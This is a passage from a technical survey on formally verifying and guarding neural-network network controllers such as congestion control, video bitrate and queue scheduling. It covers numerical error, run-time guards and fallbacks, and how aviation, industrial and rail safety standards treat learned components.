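Engineers can often avoid exact reasoning about rounding by proving slightly more than they need. Under heavy loss and steady delay, the toy controller's output is provably −0.7 or lower, and the sender slows down whenever the output is negative. If the running code's output differs from the verified model's by less than 0.7, it is still negative, so the sender still slows down.

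The actual rounding error is far smaller. In this region the toy controller adds and multiplies a few numbers no larger than 3, so its total error is below one millionth in the 32-bit format and below 0.005 in the 16-bit format.

Rounding error can break a property proved without a margin. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never falls as *x* rises. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.000003. This tiny drop violates a property that allows no drop. Most of diffRL's properties are less fragile because they have a tolerance, though a query can still fail by a tiny amount if the true change lies exactly at the limit.

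whiRL's heavy-loss query asks only whether the output can be zero or more. An UNSAT answer therefore doesn't reveal how far below zero the output stays. To obtain a margin of *e*, an engineer can change the forbidden output from *y* ≥ 0 to *y* ≥ −*e*, and binary search can find the largest *e* that the verifier can prove.

For a controller such as Pensieve, which picks the action with the highest output, two outputs can shift in opposite directions. If rounding changes each by at most *e*, the running code can choose bitrate *i* only when

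*L*ᵢ ≥ *L*ₜ − 2*e* for every other bitrate *t*.

Using this looser condition in diffRL's queries would make the proofs cover rounding without increasing the number of queries.

Errors below the margin can still weaken a guarantee that covers several decisions. With an output error of 0.1, the toy controller's output under heavy loss could be as high as −0.6. The sender would still slow down at every decision, but the simple bound on how long it takes to fall from three times the link's capacity to twice would rise from 24 decisions to 28.

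### Quantised controllers

Some controllers must run where floating-point arithmetic is slow or unavailable. Code inside an operating system's kernel usually avoids it, and the processors on network cards may not support it. Engineers can then quantise the neural network, storing its numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step.

Suppose the toy controller stores its inputs in steps of 1/8 and always rounds down. Under heavy loss, the stored sending ratio is still at least 2, and the stored latency gradient is either 0 or −0.125. The output is then at most −0.75, so the sender still slows down.

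The same code can fail on a healthy link. If the true latency gradient is −0.001, the code stores it as −0.125. The second neuron then computes ReLU(10 × (−0.125) + 0.5) = ReLU(−0.75) = 0, and the output is 0 instead of 0.245, so the sender keeps its rate unchanged when it should speed up. This error of 0.245 exceeds the 0.2 margin in the original proof for healthy links.

With steps of 1/1024, the total error in either case would be below 0.006, and both properties would hold. An engineer can therefore use the margins to decide how fine the steps need to be.

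Unlike floating-point addition, whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, provided the totals fit in the available memory. Rounding then happens only at known points, such as after a multiplication. Szász and colleagues mention whole-number arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification.

The best measured evidence on low precision is Murray's comparison of floating-point formats. Rounding is 8,192 times coarser in the 16-bit format than in the 32-bit one, and the input changes that broke certificates were roughly 4,500 to 10,000 times larger with 16 bits. But his classifiers all used floating point, so the figures don't show how a controller that uses integer arithmetic would behave.

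The decision trees on NVIDIA's network cards differ even more from the trained model. A tree gives the same output for every input in a box, so its output can jump at the box's edge, while the neural network's output changes smoothly there. The simplest solution is to verify the tree itself. An engineer can check every box that overlaps the region of interest, without splitting any ReLUs into cases.

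### Errors in verifiers and queries

A proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug. Several tools gave wrong answers in the neural network competition described earlier, and software verifiers have had similar problems. ESBMC's developers, some of whom also wrote the benchmark study, introduced a faulty version of k-induction that went unnoticed until they released an early version of their benchmark. On the current benchmark, ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts before the repair and none after it, but the tool's 2025 version gave ten.

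SAT answers are easy to check, because an engineer can run the counterexample on the deployed code. An UNSAT answer needs a proof that a separate program can check, such as the certificates Marabou can produce. The checker should be much simpler than the verifier. The annual software verification competition checks answers with other software verifiers, which can also make mistakes, so Manino and colleagues established their own verdicts and compared the tools' answers only with those.

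Even a perfect checker confirms only the answer to the query it receives. Murray tested a certifier that had a formal proof, but its certificates failed because the proof assumed that the running neural network used exact arithmetic.

The query may also be wrong. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival verification tool, traces an error in whiRL's Aurora results to a wrongly encoded property, and reports that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. The error may be related to the conflicting claims about Aurora under excellent conditions. A certificate would not have exposed it, since it would have been a valid proof of the wrong statement. Running several verifiers on the same query would also miss this kind of error, so someone else should rewrite the query from the original requirement.

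### New proofs after updates

A proof applies to one set of weights, and retraining changes them. More training can undo a property that held before, as happened with Pensieve in the diffRL study. Other updates can invalidate part of the argument even if the weights stay the same.

| What changes | What an engineer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| weights or architecture | all queries about the neural network, and the bound on rounding error |
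| number format, software library, compiler or processor | the bound on rounding error, and its comparison with the margins |
| encoder | the encoder's proof, and any query that includes the encoder |

For the version of CMARS with 30 allocation levels, diffRL generates 420 queries, each with a limit of ten minutes. Repeating them one after another could take up to 70 hours, though separate machines could share the work. An operator who retrains a controller every night would have to run fewer queries or use a neural network that is quicker to verify.

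A changed network may not need a new proof if the original properties held with enough margin. The earlier repair to the toy controller reduced one output weight from 0.5 to 0.3. On healthy links and under heavy loss with steady delay, the second neuron's value is at most 0.6, so the repair changes the output by at most 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Both properties still hold because their margins, 0.2 and 0.7, are larger than this. The faulty repair, which changed the constant in the second neuron, lowered the output on healthy links by 0.2 to 0.3. This eliminated the margin, and the sender never sped up.

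For a real controller, a verifier would have to bound the difference between the old and new policies over the whole region. That query contains two neural networks, so it will often be harder than repeating the original query. Bounding the difference is more likely to be worthwhile when a single bound can show that many properties still hold.

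## Checking and correcting the controller while it runs

Engineers have to repeat a proof about a policy after every retraining, and the proof stops applying when the communication network behaves in a way the proof's model left out. They can instead use a run-time guard, which checks each action the policy proposes and can replace it before it takes effect. This lets them guarantee something about the executed actions without trusting the policy. The guard is usually a small piece of conventional code, which is far easier to verify than a neural network.

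### A guard for the toy controller

On a link with a deep buffer, the toy congestion controller can output *y* = 0.25 when the sending ratio *r* is 2, so the sender speeds up while losing half its packets. A rule that executes the smaller of *y* and −0.1 whenever *r* ≥ 2 prevents this. The sender then lowers its rate by about 0.25 percent instead of raising it by about 0.6 percent.

The one-line proof is that the smaller of *y* and −0.1 can't exceed −0.1, whatever the neural network outputs, so the result still holds after retraining. On the shallow-buffered link from earlier, any policy with this guard cuts a sender's rate from three times the link's capacity to twice the capacity within 163 decisions. The toy policy does so within 24, and the guard doesn't change *y* there because it is already −0.7 or lower.

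The guard has major limitations. It does nothing when *r* is below 2, so a bad policy could send the rate straight back up. It also does nothing while a deep buffer is filling, because no packets are missing yet, even though the toy controller does the most harm then. If radio interference destroys half the packets, the guard keeps cutting the rate, by at least half every 278 decisions, without reducing the loss.

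A faulty encoder can disable the guard. In the earlier example, an encoder that divides *r* by 10 makes the neural network speed up under heavy loss. If the guard reads the same encoded value, which is then between 0.2 and 0.3, its condition is false and it doesn't intervene.

The guard should therefore take its own measurements. It can count the packets sent and delivered, and act whenever twice the number delivered is no more than the number sent. If 45 packets out of 100 arrive, it compares 90 with 100 and limits the output to −0.1, whatever the encoder has done. This check needs no division, so it also works when nothing arrives. It still depends on the packet counters being accurate.

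### The certified operator

*Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to packets waiting in queues. Its certified operator (a mathematical term, not a network company) is a program that decides how much of a link's capacity each queue receives. At each time step, or tick, a policy proposes a division of the capacity. The guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, which may be a neural network, a simple rule or even an attacker's program.

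The only model of the network is a formula for how a queue changes:

*q*(*t* + 1) = max(0, *q*(*t*) + *A*(*t*) − *s*(*t*)).

Here *q* is the backlog, *A* is the amount of traffic that arrives, and *s* is the amount removed, either by sending it or by dropping it. Nobody knows *A*(*t*) in advance, so the certified operator uses a traffic envelope *E*(*t*), an upper limit on what may arrive during the tick. The backlog stays within its limit *q*ₘₐₓ if

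*q*(*t*) + *E*(*t*) − *s*(*t*) ≤ *q*ₘₐₓ, or equivalently *s*(*t*) ≥ *q*(*t*) + *E*(*t*) − *q*ₘₐₓ.

This sets a minimum amount to remove from each queue. The certified operator then projects the policy's proposed action, which means it executes the closest action that meets every minimum and fits within the link's capacity.

Suppose a link sends up to 100 packets per tick from an urgent queue and a bulk queue, and must not drop any. The policy neglects the urgent queue.

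| Packets | Urgent queue | Bulk queue |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog now | 80 | 40 |
| Envelope | 50 | 60 |
| Backlog limit | 100 | 80 |
| Minimum removal | 30 | 20 |
| Policy's proposal | 10 | 90 |
| Executed action | 30 | 70 |
| Largest possible backlog afterwards | 100 | 30 |

The proposal could have let the urgent queue grow to 120 packets. Projection moves 20 packets' worth of capacity to that queue and otherwise changes the proposal as little as possible.

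A second rule applies once a queue passes a lower threshold, for example 90 packets. The certified operator must then remove more packets than the envelope allows to arrive. With a margin of 5, it would have to remove at least 55 packets from the urgent queue in the next tick, so the backlog would shrink by at least 5. From this rule, Bilal and colleagues prove that the average backlog stays bounded in the long run.

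#### When no permitted action exists

If the link's capacity drops to 40 packets, no division can meet both minimums, which add up to 50. The certified operator then uses a fallback that allows a shortfall but penalises it heavily. Here the fallback sends 20 packets from each queue, and the urgent queue may exceed its limit by 10. A status flag signals to the rest of the system whether the fallback is in use.

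| Status | Action executed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | the permitted action closest to the proposal | the limits hold if the envelope, the backlog figure and the assumed service are right |
| Infeasible | the fallback | none, but the log records the size of the shortfall |
| Missing envelope or backlog figure | a safe holding action or the fallback | none that depends on the missing information |

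When dropping packets is allowed, a certified backlog limit doesn't guarantee delivery. In the example with reduced capacity, dropping 10 urgent packets would satisfy both limits and change the result from "infeasible" to "certified". A network operator who cares about delivery also has to cap the dropping or set a minimum service for the urgent queue, and the framework supports both.

#### Where the envelope comes from

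The safest envelope comes from a contract that the network enforces, such as one limiting a customer to 40 packets per tick plus a burst of 10. Without a contract, Bilal and colleagues suggest taking a high percentile of recent arrivals and adding a margin. The margin is important because, with one-millisecond ticks and steady traffic, arrivals would exceed the 99th percentile about ten times a second.

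If 65 urgent packets arrive instead of 50, the certified action lets the backlog reach 115. The certified operator records this as a breach only after the packets have arrived. Other components can use the record to avoid relying on the result, but it can't undo the excess.

The backlog figure may also be out of date. Suppose the latest reading for the urgent queue is 40 packets and two ticks old, the envelope allows 50 arrivals per tick, and the link has removed 30 per tick since. The backlog could be as high as 40 + 100 − 60 = 80, the figure in the table. If only 35 packets arrived in each tick, the true backlog is 50, so no minimum applied to the urgent queue and the correction was unnecessary. Slower measurements make unnecessary corrections more common.

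Several certified operators can work in sequence. Each one gives the next an upper limit on the traffic it may send, and the next includes that limit in its own envelope. If the network has loops, an increase in the assumed inflow must also cause a smaller increase in the traffic that returns. For example, if assuming 100 more packets of inflow adds 60 packets to the returning traffic, the next increases are 36, 21.6 and so on, which add up to a finite total. If it adds 100 or more, the envelopes keep growing.

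#### Requested and delivered service

A real scheduler may send less than the certified operator requests, because it handles whole packets, groups them into batches or shares the link with other traffic. Bilal and colleagues allow for this with a service-tracking factor κ:

delivered service ≥ κ × requested service.

If κ is 0.8, the certified operator has to request 37.5 packets to be sure of sending 30. A low κ therefore wastes capacity. The two minimums in the table total 50 packets, half the link's nominal capacity, but they would no longer fit on the link if κ were below 0.5.

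The suggested way to measure κ is to record the ratio of delivered to requested service, take a low percentile such as the first, and subtract a margin. The formula then raises any result below a configured floor to that floor, which can invalidate the guarantee. If the scheduler delivers only half of the requested service and the floor is 0.7, the certified operator relies on service that isn't delivered.

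Bilal and colleagues tested the system in a Python simulator that removes exactly the traffic the action specifies, as long as enough is waiting. They left real Linux and hardware schedulers to future work, so the tests provide no evidence about the value of κ in practice. In the simulator, the certified operator made little difference to two harmless policies. It greatly reduced the longest delays under a policy designed to starve some queues, although not every tick was certified.

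The calculation took an average of 37 microseconds for 128 queues and 335 microseconds for 512. Both times fit within a one-millisecond tick but exceed the 10 to 30 microseconds that Soldati and colleagues give for link adaptation. They exclude the time needed to run the policy, collect measurements and apply the action. The team also did not formally verify the software that builds the constraints and solves the projection, so a bug there could produce a false "certified" result.

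### Turning failures into rules

The certified operator works because a queue follows a simple formula, but no such formula gives a congestion controller's throughput across an unknown path. REGUARD, which Hè and colleagues built, handles such cases by starting from observed failures.

REGUARD searches for conditions with high regret, where the learned controller does much worse than the best of several alternatives. For Sage, the alternatives are BBR, CUBIC and NewReno. Each runs on its own emulated link, and all the links change capacity, delay and loss at the same times. The lossy scenario in which Sage had 94 percent less throughput than BBR is one of the failures that motivated the work.

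The losses of 43 to 64 percent mentioned earlier for Sage, Pensieve and Park come from the paper's summary. The detailed results include percentages only for Sage (63.8, compared with 1.7 on normal recordings) and Park (43.5, compared with 0.3). Pensieve's result is instead an average gap of 4.84 on a logarithmic scale of viewing quality, compared with 1.09 on normal recordings.

#### What the lower bound certifies

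A failure that REGUARD finds is a lower bound on the worst case, and how close it comes depends partly on how well the search worked. Hè and colleagues say they don't claim that any particular learning algorithm always gets close to the optimum. The result also covers only the conditions the network operator allowed in the search, such as loss below a chosen maximum.

Regret also depends on which alternatives the controller is compared with. A controller could match BBR, CUBIC and NewReno everywhere and still perform much worse than a better algorithm would. Pensieve is compared with a program that knows the bandwidth for the next few chunks and tries every sequence of bitrates. No real player has this knowledge, so the comparison may be too harsh, and some of Pensieve's regret may be unavoidable.

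#### From a failure to a correction

REGUARD converts the failures into rules in four steps:

1. It compares the learned controller's decisions with those of the alternative that did best under the same conditions. A state counts as risky if the alternative did better from there and the regret for the whole run is above a threshold.
2. It labels each state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain", depending on how the two decisions differed.
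3. A rule learner looks for simple conditions that predict the label, such as a delay above the 95th percentile of normal traffic.
4. During operation, REGUARD compares the current measurements with the rules and corrects the action if one matches. Otherwise the controller's action goes ahead.

In the difficult scenarios, for example, Park sent 76 percent of all jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98 percent of decisions. One rule marks a state as risky when a small job arrives, the slow server is busier than others and a particular fast server has room. Other rules determine which servers are allowed, and REGUARD picks the allowed server that Park ranks highest.

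In the first round, the rules closed 79 percent of the gap for Park, 80 percent for Sage and 85 percent for Pensieve. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers and learned new rules from the failures it found. After three rounds, the average gap in the scenarios found for Sage fell to 3.8 percent. Performance on normal recordings improved slightly, whereas retraining on difficult scenarios had often made it worse.

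The rules helped less with some failures found by other search methods. For scenarios from a tool named Indago, they closed only 22 percent of the gap for Pensieve and 36 percent for Park, though these gaps were much smaller to begin with. The rules are based on a limited number of runs and come with no proof, so some dangerous states may match none of them.

Even when a rule matches, the correction may be too small. REGUARD's correction for Sage moves the action by a fixed step. If the toy controller outputs 0.25 and the step is 0.1, the corrected output is 0.15 and the sender still speeds up. The earlier toy guard forces the output below zero, however wrong the policy is. REGUARD's correction for Pensieve is closer to that guard, because it guarantees a bitrate within the allowed range whenever a rule matches.

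### Is verification impractical for these systems?

Hè and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for controllers like these because it needs a model of the whole system. That is a strong objection to proving anything about Sage's total throughput. REGUARD avoids the problem by running the system instead of modelling it.

The argument does not apply to every useful property. Amir and colleagues verified properties of Pensieve, one of the three controllers in the REGUARD study, without a packet-level model. They point out that a video download always ends, so every relevant requirement for Pensieve is a safety property, which makes verification easier. The certified operator does not model even the policy, yet it guarantees a limit on real queues under stated assumptions.

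Under the transfer rule from earlier, a simplified model is useful as long as it allows everything the real network can do. When that is uncertain, engineers can check the model's assumptions during operation, as *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) argues. A proof that holds only for certain inputs should come with a guard that detects all other inputs and triggers a safe response.

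Search can also reveal failures that a verifier would miss because nobody thought to check for them. Sage's overreaction to occasional loss might have been one. Once REGUARD has revealed such a failure, an engineer can specify a property that rules it out and try to prove that a repaired controller satisfies it.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Some methods derive the run-time check from the proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies one such method, ModelPlex, to a simulated car. ModelPlex starts from a set of control actions that engineers have proved safe and produces a formula that relates the values before and after each decision. If the neural network's decision satisfies the formula, the proof covers it without anyone inspecting the network's internals.

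*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that a monitor can't directly check every verified property. Liveness properties are one example, since no finite run can violate them. Replacing "eventually" with a deadline such as "within 24 decisions" gives a property that the monitor can check.

A proof's assumptions can be hard to check because a controller can't directly observe, for example, whether its sender is alone on a link or whether the link's capacity is constant. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates. If a proof needs three independent assumptions, and each holds with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three hold is about 0.73.

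Such estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds in 90 percent of the cases where its monitor reports 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms and missed alarms differently, because only missed alarms are unsafe. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimates predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did.

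The assumptions also have to be relevant to safety. Ruchkin and colleagues note that a monitor for a proof that assumes no measurement noise would raise the alarm almost constantly. A monitor for whiRL's "excellent" conditions would have a similar weakness, because ordinary timing noise can take a healthy connection outside them.

A monitor can also repeat part of the verification while the controller runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a safety certificate only for the states the system could reach soon, not every possible state. This worked with little overhead in a simulated satellite docking task. A congestion controller would need a model of which states it could reach next, so this approach doesn't avoid the problem Hè and colleagues raise.

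### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can use a cruder check when they have no proof whose assumptions they could monitor. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for signs that Pensieve was operating under conditions unlike those in its training. When the signs persisted, the player switched to a simple algorithm that chooses the bitrate from the state of the buffer. They compared three signals:

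- recent throughput that looks unlike the training data;
- disagreement among five copies of the policy about which bitrate to choose;
- disagreement among five neural networks that predict how well the rest of the video will go.

They used six sets of network recordings, two from real mobile networks and four synthetic, and tested Pensieve on all 30 combinations where the training and test sets differed. Without a guard, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer-based algorithm and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three signals improved its average and worst results, and the throughput signal improved both the most.

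Disagreement among policies was the least reliable signal, and using it still gave worse results on average than choosing at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that good policies can differ even under familiar conditions, so the threshold for raising an alarm has to be high. This agrees with the later Aurora experiment on choosing among trained copies, where good policies also disagreed considerably on unfamiliar inputs.

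With every signal, Pensieve with a guard did worse under familiar conditions than Pensieve alone, because false alarms sometimes switched control away from Pensieve. It still did better than the buffer-based algorithm. A higher threshold reduces this loss but lets the learned controller make bad decisions for longer.

False alarms add up quickly in a fast controller. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal decisions raises 86,400 false alarms a day if the controller decides every 10 milliseconds. Requiring three flags in a row, as Rotman and colleagues did for the throughput signal, would reduce that to about nine if the errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the number would be higher. Waiting for three flags also delays the switch, and for Pensieve three decisions cover 12 seconds of video.

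### Switching to a conventional algorithm

Control engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the safe controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. Suppose a video player has 10 seconds of video in its buffer, and Pensieve requests a chunk of 17.2 megabits just before the bandwidth drops to 0.6 megabits per second. The download takes about 29 seconds, so unless the player can cancel it, the video freezes for about 19 seconds before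 the safe controller makes its first decision. A rule that waits for the buffer to run low would switch to the safe controller too late.

Most fallbacks in networking also can't be assumed safe. CCAC found conditions in which BBR gets stuck at a very low rate, even though CUBIC and BBR have decades of engineering behind them. The certified operator's fallback gives no hard guarantee. Switching from a learned controller to a conventional one may replace one kind of failure with another, so engineers need to test or verify the fallback under the conditions that trigger it.

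Frequent switching between the learned controller and its fallback can itself cause harm. If a guard returns control as soon as conditions improve, the learned controller may recreate the problem and trigger the guard again. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), a study of several AI agents controlling one mobile network, prevents frequent switching by keeping each choice in place for at least 8 seconds. An action in that network takes about 7 seconds to show an effect, so the wait allows the result of one change to appear before the next is made. In a safety guard, such a wait should delay only the return to the learned controller, since the switch to the fallback may be urgent.

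Blending the two controllers' actions avoids sudden jumps but isn't necessarily safe. If the toy policy outputs 0.25 and the guard requires −0.1, an equal mix gives 0.075 and the sender speeds up. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists the difficulty of formally certifying blended control as a reason to prefer a clean switch.

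#### How late is too late

*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026) measured how quickly a correction loses its value. In a simplified simulation of a single radio cell, conditions changed just as a new learned controller replaced a trusted one. Keeping the new controller led to an average service deficit of 47.0. Returning to the old one when performance fell below a threshold reduced this to 20.5, and gradually shifting control back reduced it to 7.6.

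When the corrective command arrived five control steps late, the deficit was 46.3 with the threshold rule and 35.0 with the gradual shift. With a delay of 40 steps, even the gradual shift was only 5.6 percent better than doing nothing. The steps have no fixed length in seconds, so these figures don't give a deadline for real networks. The mobile standards that Kumar reviewed include switching and fallback but don't set a deadline either.

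Kumar recommends that each device keep a conventional mode it can enter without outside instructions, because the connection that carries the command may have failed too. A forged fallback command would only deprive the network of the learned controller's benefits, whereas a blocked one could leave a faulty controller running. Switching is harder when a phone and a base station each run half of a learned compression system, because if only one switches, the base station may be unable to decode what the phone sends.

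Guards can also conflict when several learned controllers share a network. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, warn that decisions that are acceptable individually may be harmful together. Suppose two controllers each check that 60 percent of a link is free, and both checks pass before either controller reserves that capacity. The link then ends up with reservations for 120 percent of its capacity. They propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and checking them again whenever another controller changes something they depend on. They have outlined an architecture for this but have not yet tested it.

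## What safety standards and laws ask of a learned component

In aviation, rail and some other industries, engineers who find a proof or a run-time guard convincing also need an authority's approval. As of December 2026, none of the standards, laws and guidance covered here requires a formal proof about a learned controller. Some allow proofs as evidence, and aviation has the most detailed rules on when a proof counts.

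### When a proof may replace a test

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, in 2011. Its companion, DO-278A, covers ground systems for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management, so it would apply to the ground side of a data link between aircraft and air traffic controllers. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333, adds rules for developers who use proofs with either standard.

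Without the supplement, developers test the program against each requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have run. DO-333 lets them replace many of these tests with proofs, on several conditions:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The developers must justify that the method is sound.
- They must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, including assumptions about the computer that will run the code.

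Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic. To meet the condition on assumptions, the developers would have to show that rounding can't invalidate the result.

When proofs replace tests, developers also need a substitute for test coverage, because untested code might do something outside the requirements. DO-333 requires them to show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unneeded parts.

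Ordinary coverage reveals very little about a neural network. The toy congestion controller has two ReLUs, and two tests can run both branches of each. With a sending ratio of 2 and a latency gradient of 0, both ReLUs are active and the output is −0.75, so the sender slows down as it should. With a sending ratio of 1 and a latency gradient of −0.1, both ReLUs return zero and the sender holds its rate. These tests achieve full coverage but miss the fault at a sending ratio of 2 and a latency gradient of 0.2, where the sender wrongly speeds up.

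Under DO-333, developers who prove a property of the source code also have to show that the compiler preserved it in the executable code. The FAS user group's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) covers how to claim certification credit for this, for both aircraft and ground systems. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes a detailed process for programs written in SPARK, which its developers have discussed with the American and European aviation authorities. Even with such a process, developers have to test the software on the target computer to show that it works with the hardware.

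A learned controller adds another step because the usual proof is about a file of weights, not source code. Developers would first have to show that the source code computes what the file describes, then that the compiler preserved that computation. The tests of software verifiers on neural network code showed that current tools can rarely prove properties of the complete source code directly.

NASA commissioned *DO-333 case studies* from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 because developers and authorities were expected to need more guidance than the DO-333 supplement provides. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs before DO-333 existed, but the software it verified was conventional code that engineers had written to meet stated requirements.

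### Qualifying the verifier

Verifiers can have bugs, so aviation has separate rules for tools. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it automates, reduces or replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. DO-330 describes how to qualify tools at five levels. The strictest level applies to tools, such as code generators, that could insert an error into the most critical software.

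A neural network verifier can fail to detect an error, but it can't insert one. If it only replaces the tests for the property it proves, the lowest qualification level applies, and the developers mainly have to show that the tool meets its requirements in the intended use. The level can rise if they also use its result to justify leaving out something else. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller always slows down under heavy loss, and the developers then remove the run-time guard that enforced this. If the result were wrong, the fault would go undetected and the guard against it would be gone. For the most critical software, the verifier would then need the second-lowest level.

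Developers can use certificates to avoid qualifying the verifier. If a separate program checks every case in a Marabou certificate, that program verifies Marabou's output, so the developers need to qualify only the checker. The checker is simpler than the verifier, and it doesn't need to change when the verifier gains a faster search method, as long as the certificate format stays the same. People still have to review the query.

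### Aviation's rules for trained models

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for an individual neural network weight. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts functions that engineers hard-code from requirements with functions inferred from data during training.

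The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an approach since before any standard existed. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue dates from 2024, has developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represents those conditions. It also distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft or ground system. Developers must identify each conversion between the two, such as quantisation, and verify that it preserves the properties they rely on. They must also assess differences between the computers used for training and for operation.

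For NVIDIA's congestion controller, this would mean checking the decision trees on the network card. EASA lists formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is stable and robust, but developers can use others. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could support this kind of approval.

EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2), and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. A controller that adjusts a data link every few milliseconds leaves a person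 no time to review its decisions, so it may not fit either level.

In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says it expects evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. This evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control, meaning a record of exactly which version is in use. A proof could contribute to this evidence, but monitoring would still be necessary because the domain may change.

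#### Describing and reproducing the model

Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a more detailed standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They set up a joint committee in 2019 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft and now gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

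The draft uses a machine learning model description to address the gap between the trained model and the running code. The description must be precise enough for a programmer to reproduce the model without guessing what an operation means. An ordinary ONNX file may not be enough, because it does not specify the order of the arithmetic. Developers also choose a replication criterion, which can be exact, preserving the model's behaviour as described, or approximate, allowing differences up to a stated tolerance.

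A poorly chosen tolerance could make a proof useless. On a healthy link, storing the toy controller's inputs in steps of 1/8 can lower its output by about 0.25, to zero. With a tolerance of 0.3, this version would pass even though the sender no longer speeds up. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would fail, and the 16-bit version would still pass. Developers should set the tolerance below the smallest margin in their proofs. If they measure the differences only on test inputs, they also need to show that no other input in the region produces a larger difference.

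The description should also include the encoder, or at least define the input vector in physical units, to guard against scaling errors like the one in the toy controller's encoder.

### Functional safety in industry and rail

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, for example by shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high. The general standard is IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 for the functions whose failure would be most serious. Its 2010 edition recommends formal proof for software verification at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to explain why.

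The same edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice does not rule out learned components in general, but it predates modern neural networks and gives developers no method for approving them. A proof about a neural network could still support the verification that the standard requires, although the standard has no specific rules for relating a query over an input region to the running controller.

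ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. As a report, it contains guidance but no requirements. It classifies systems partly by how closely the learned component is tied to a safety function. The component may make decisions within the safety function, be outside it but still affect it indirectly, or be separated well enough that it can't affect safety. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements with examples.

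ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard closest to the methods in this field. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods for assessing a neural network's robustness, and it accepts proof. Its stability property resembles the robustness checks in diffRL, while its reachability property concerns which states a system can enter over several steps. No law requires the standard for network controllers, and a developer can follow it without proving anything about the encoder or the deployed code.

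#### When the network is outside the safety function

The rail industry has used software proofs for decades. Engineers used a formal method called B to develop the control software for the driverless Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998. The European software standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal proof at safety integrity levels (SIL) 3 and 4. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, but neither standard provides a complete method for approving a trained neural network in a safety function.

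Another rail standard, EN 50159, matters more for communication networks. It covers safety-related messages sent over a network that the railway can't fully trust. The network may repeat, delete, insert, reorder, corrupt or delay messages, and an attacker may forge them, so the equipment at each end adds sequence numbers, time stamps and checks, and rejects any message that fails them. Engineers call such a network a black channel because the safety argument doesn't depend on what happens inside it.

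If a learned radio scheduler delays a message authorizing a train to proceed, the train's equipment detects the delay and applies the brakes. Passengers lose time, but the train remains safe. The railway needs a proof or strong tests for the software that detects the late message, while a proof about the scheduler would mainly help trains run on time. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the scheduler would probably count as having an indirect effect, because its failures make the safety function act more often.

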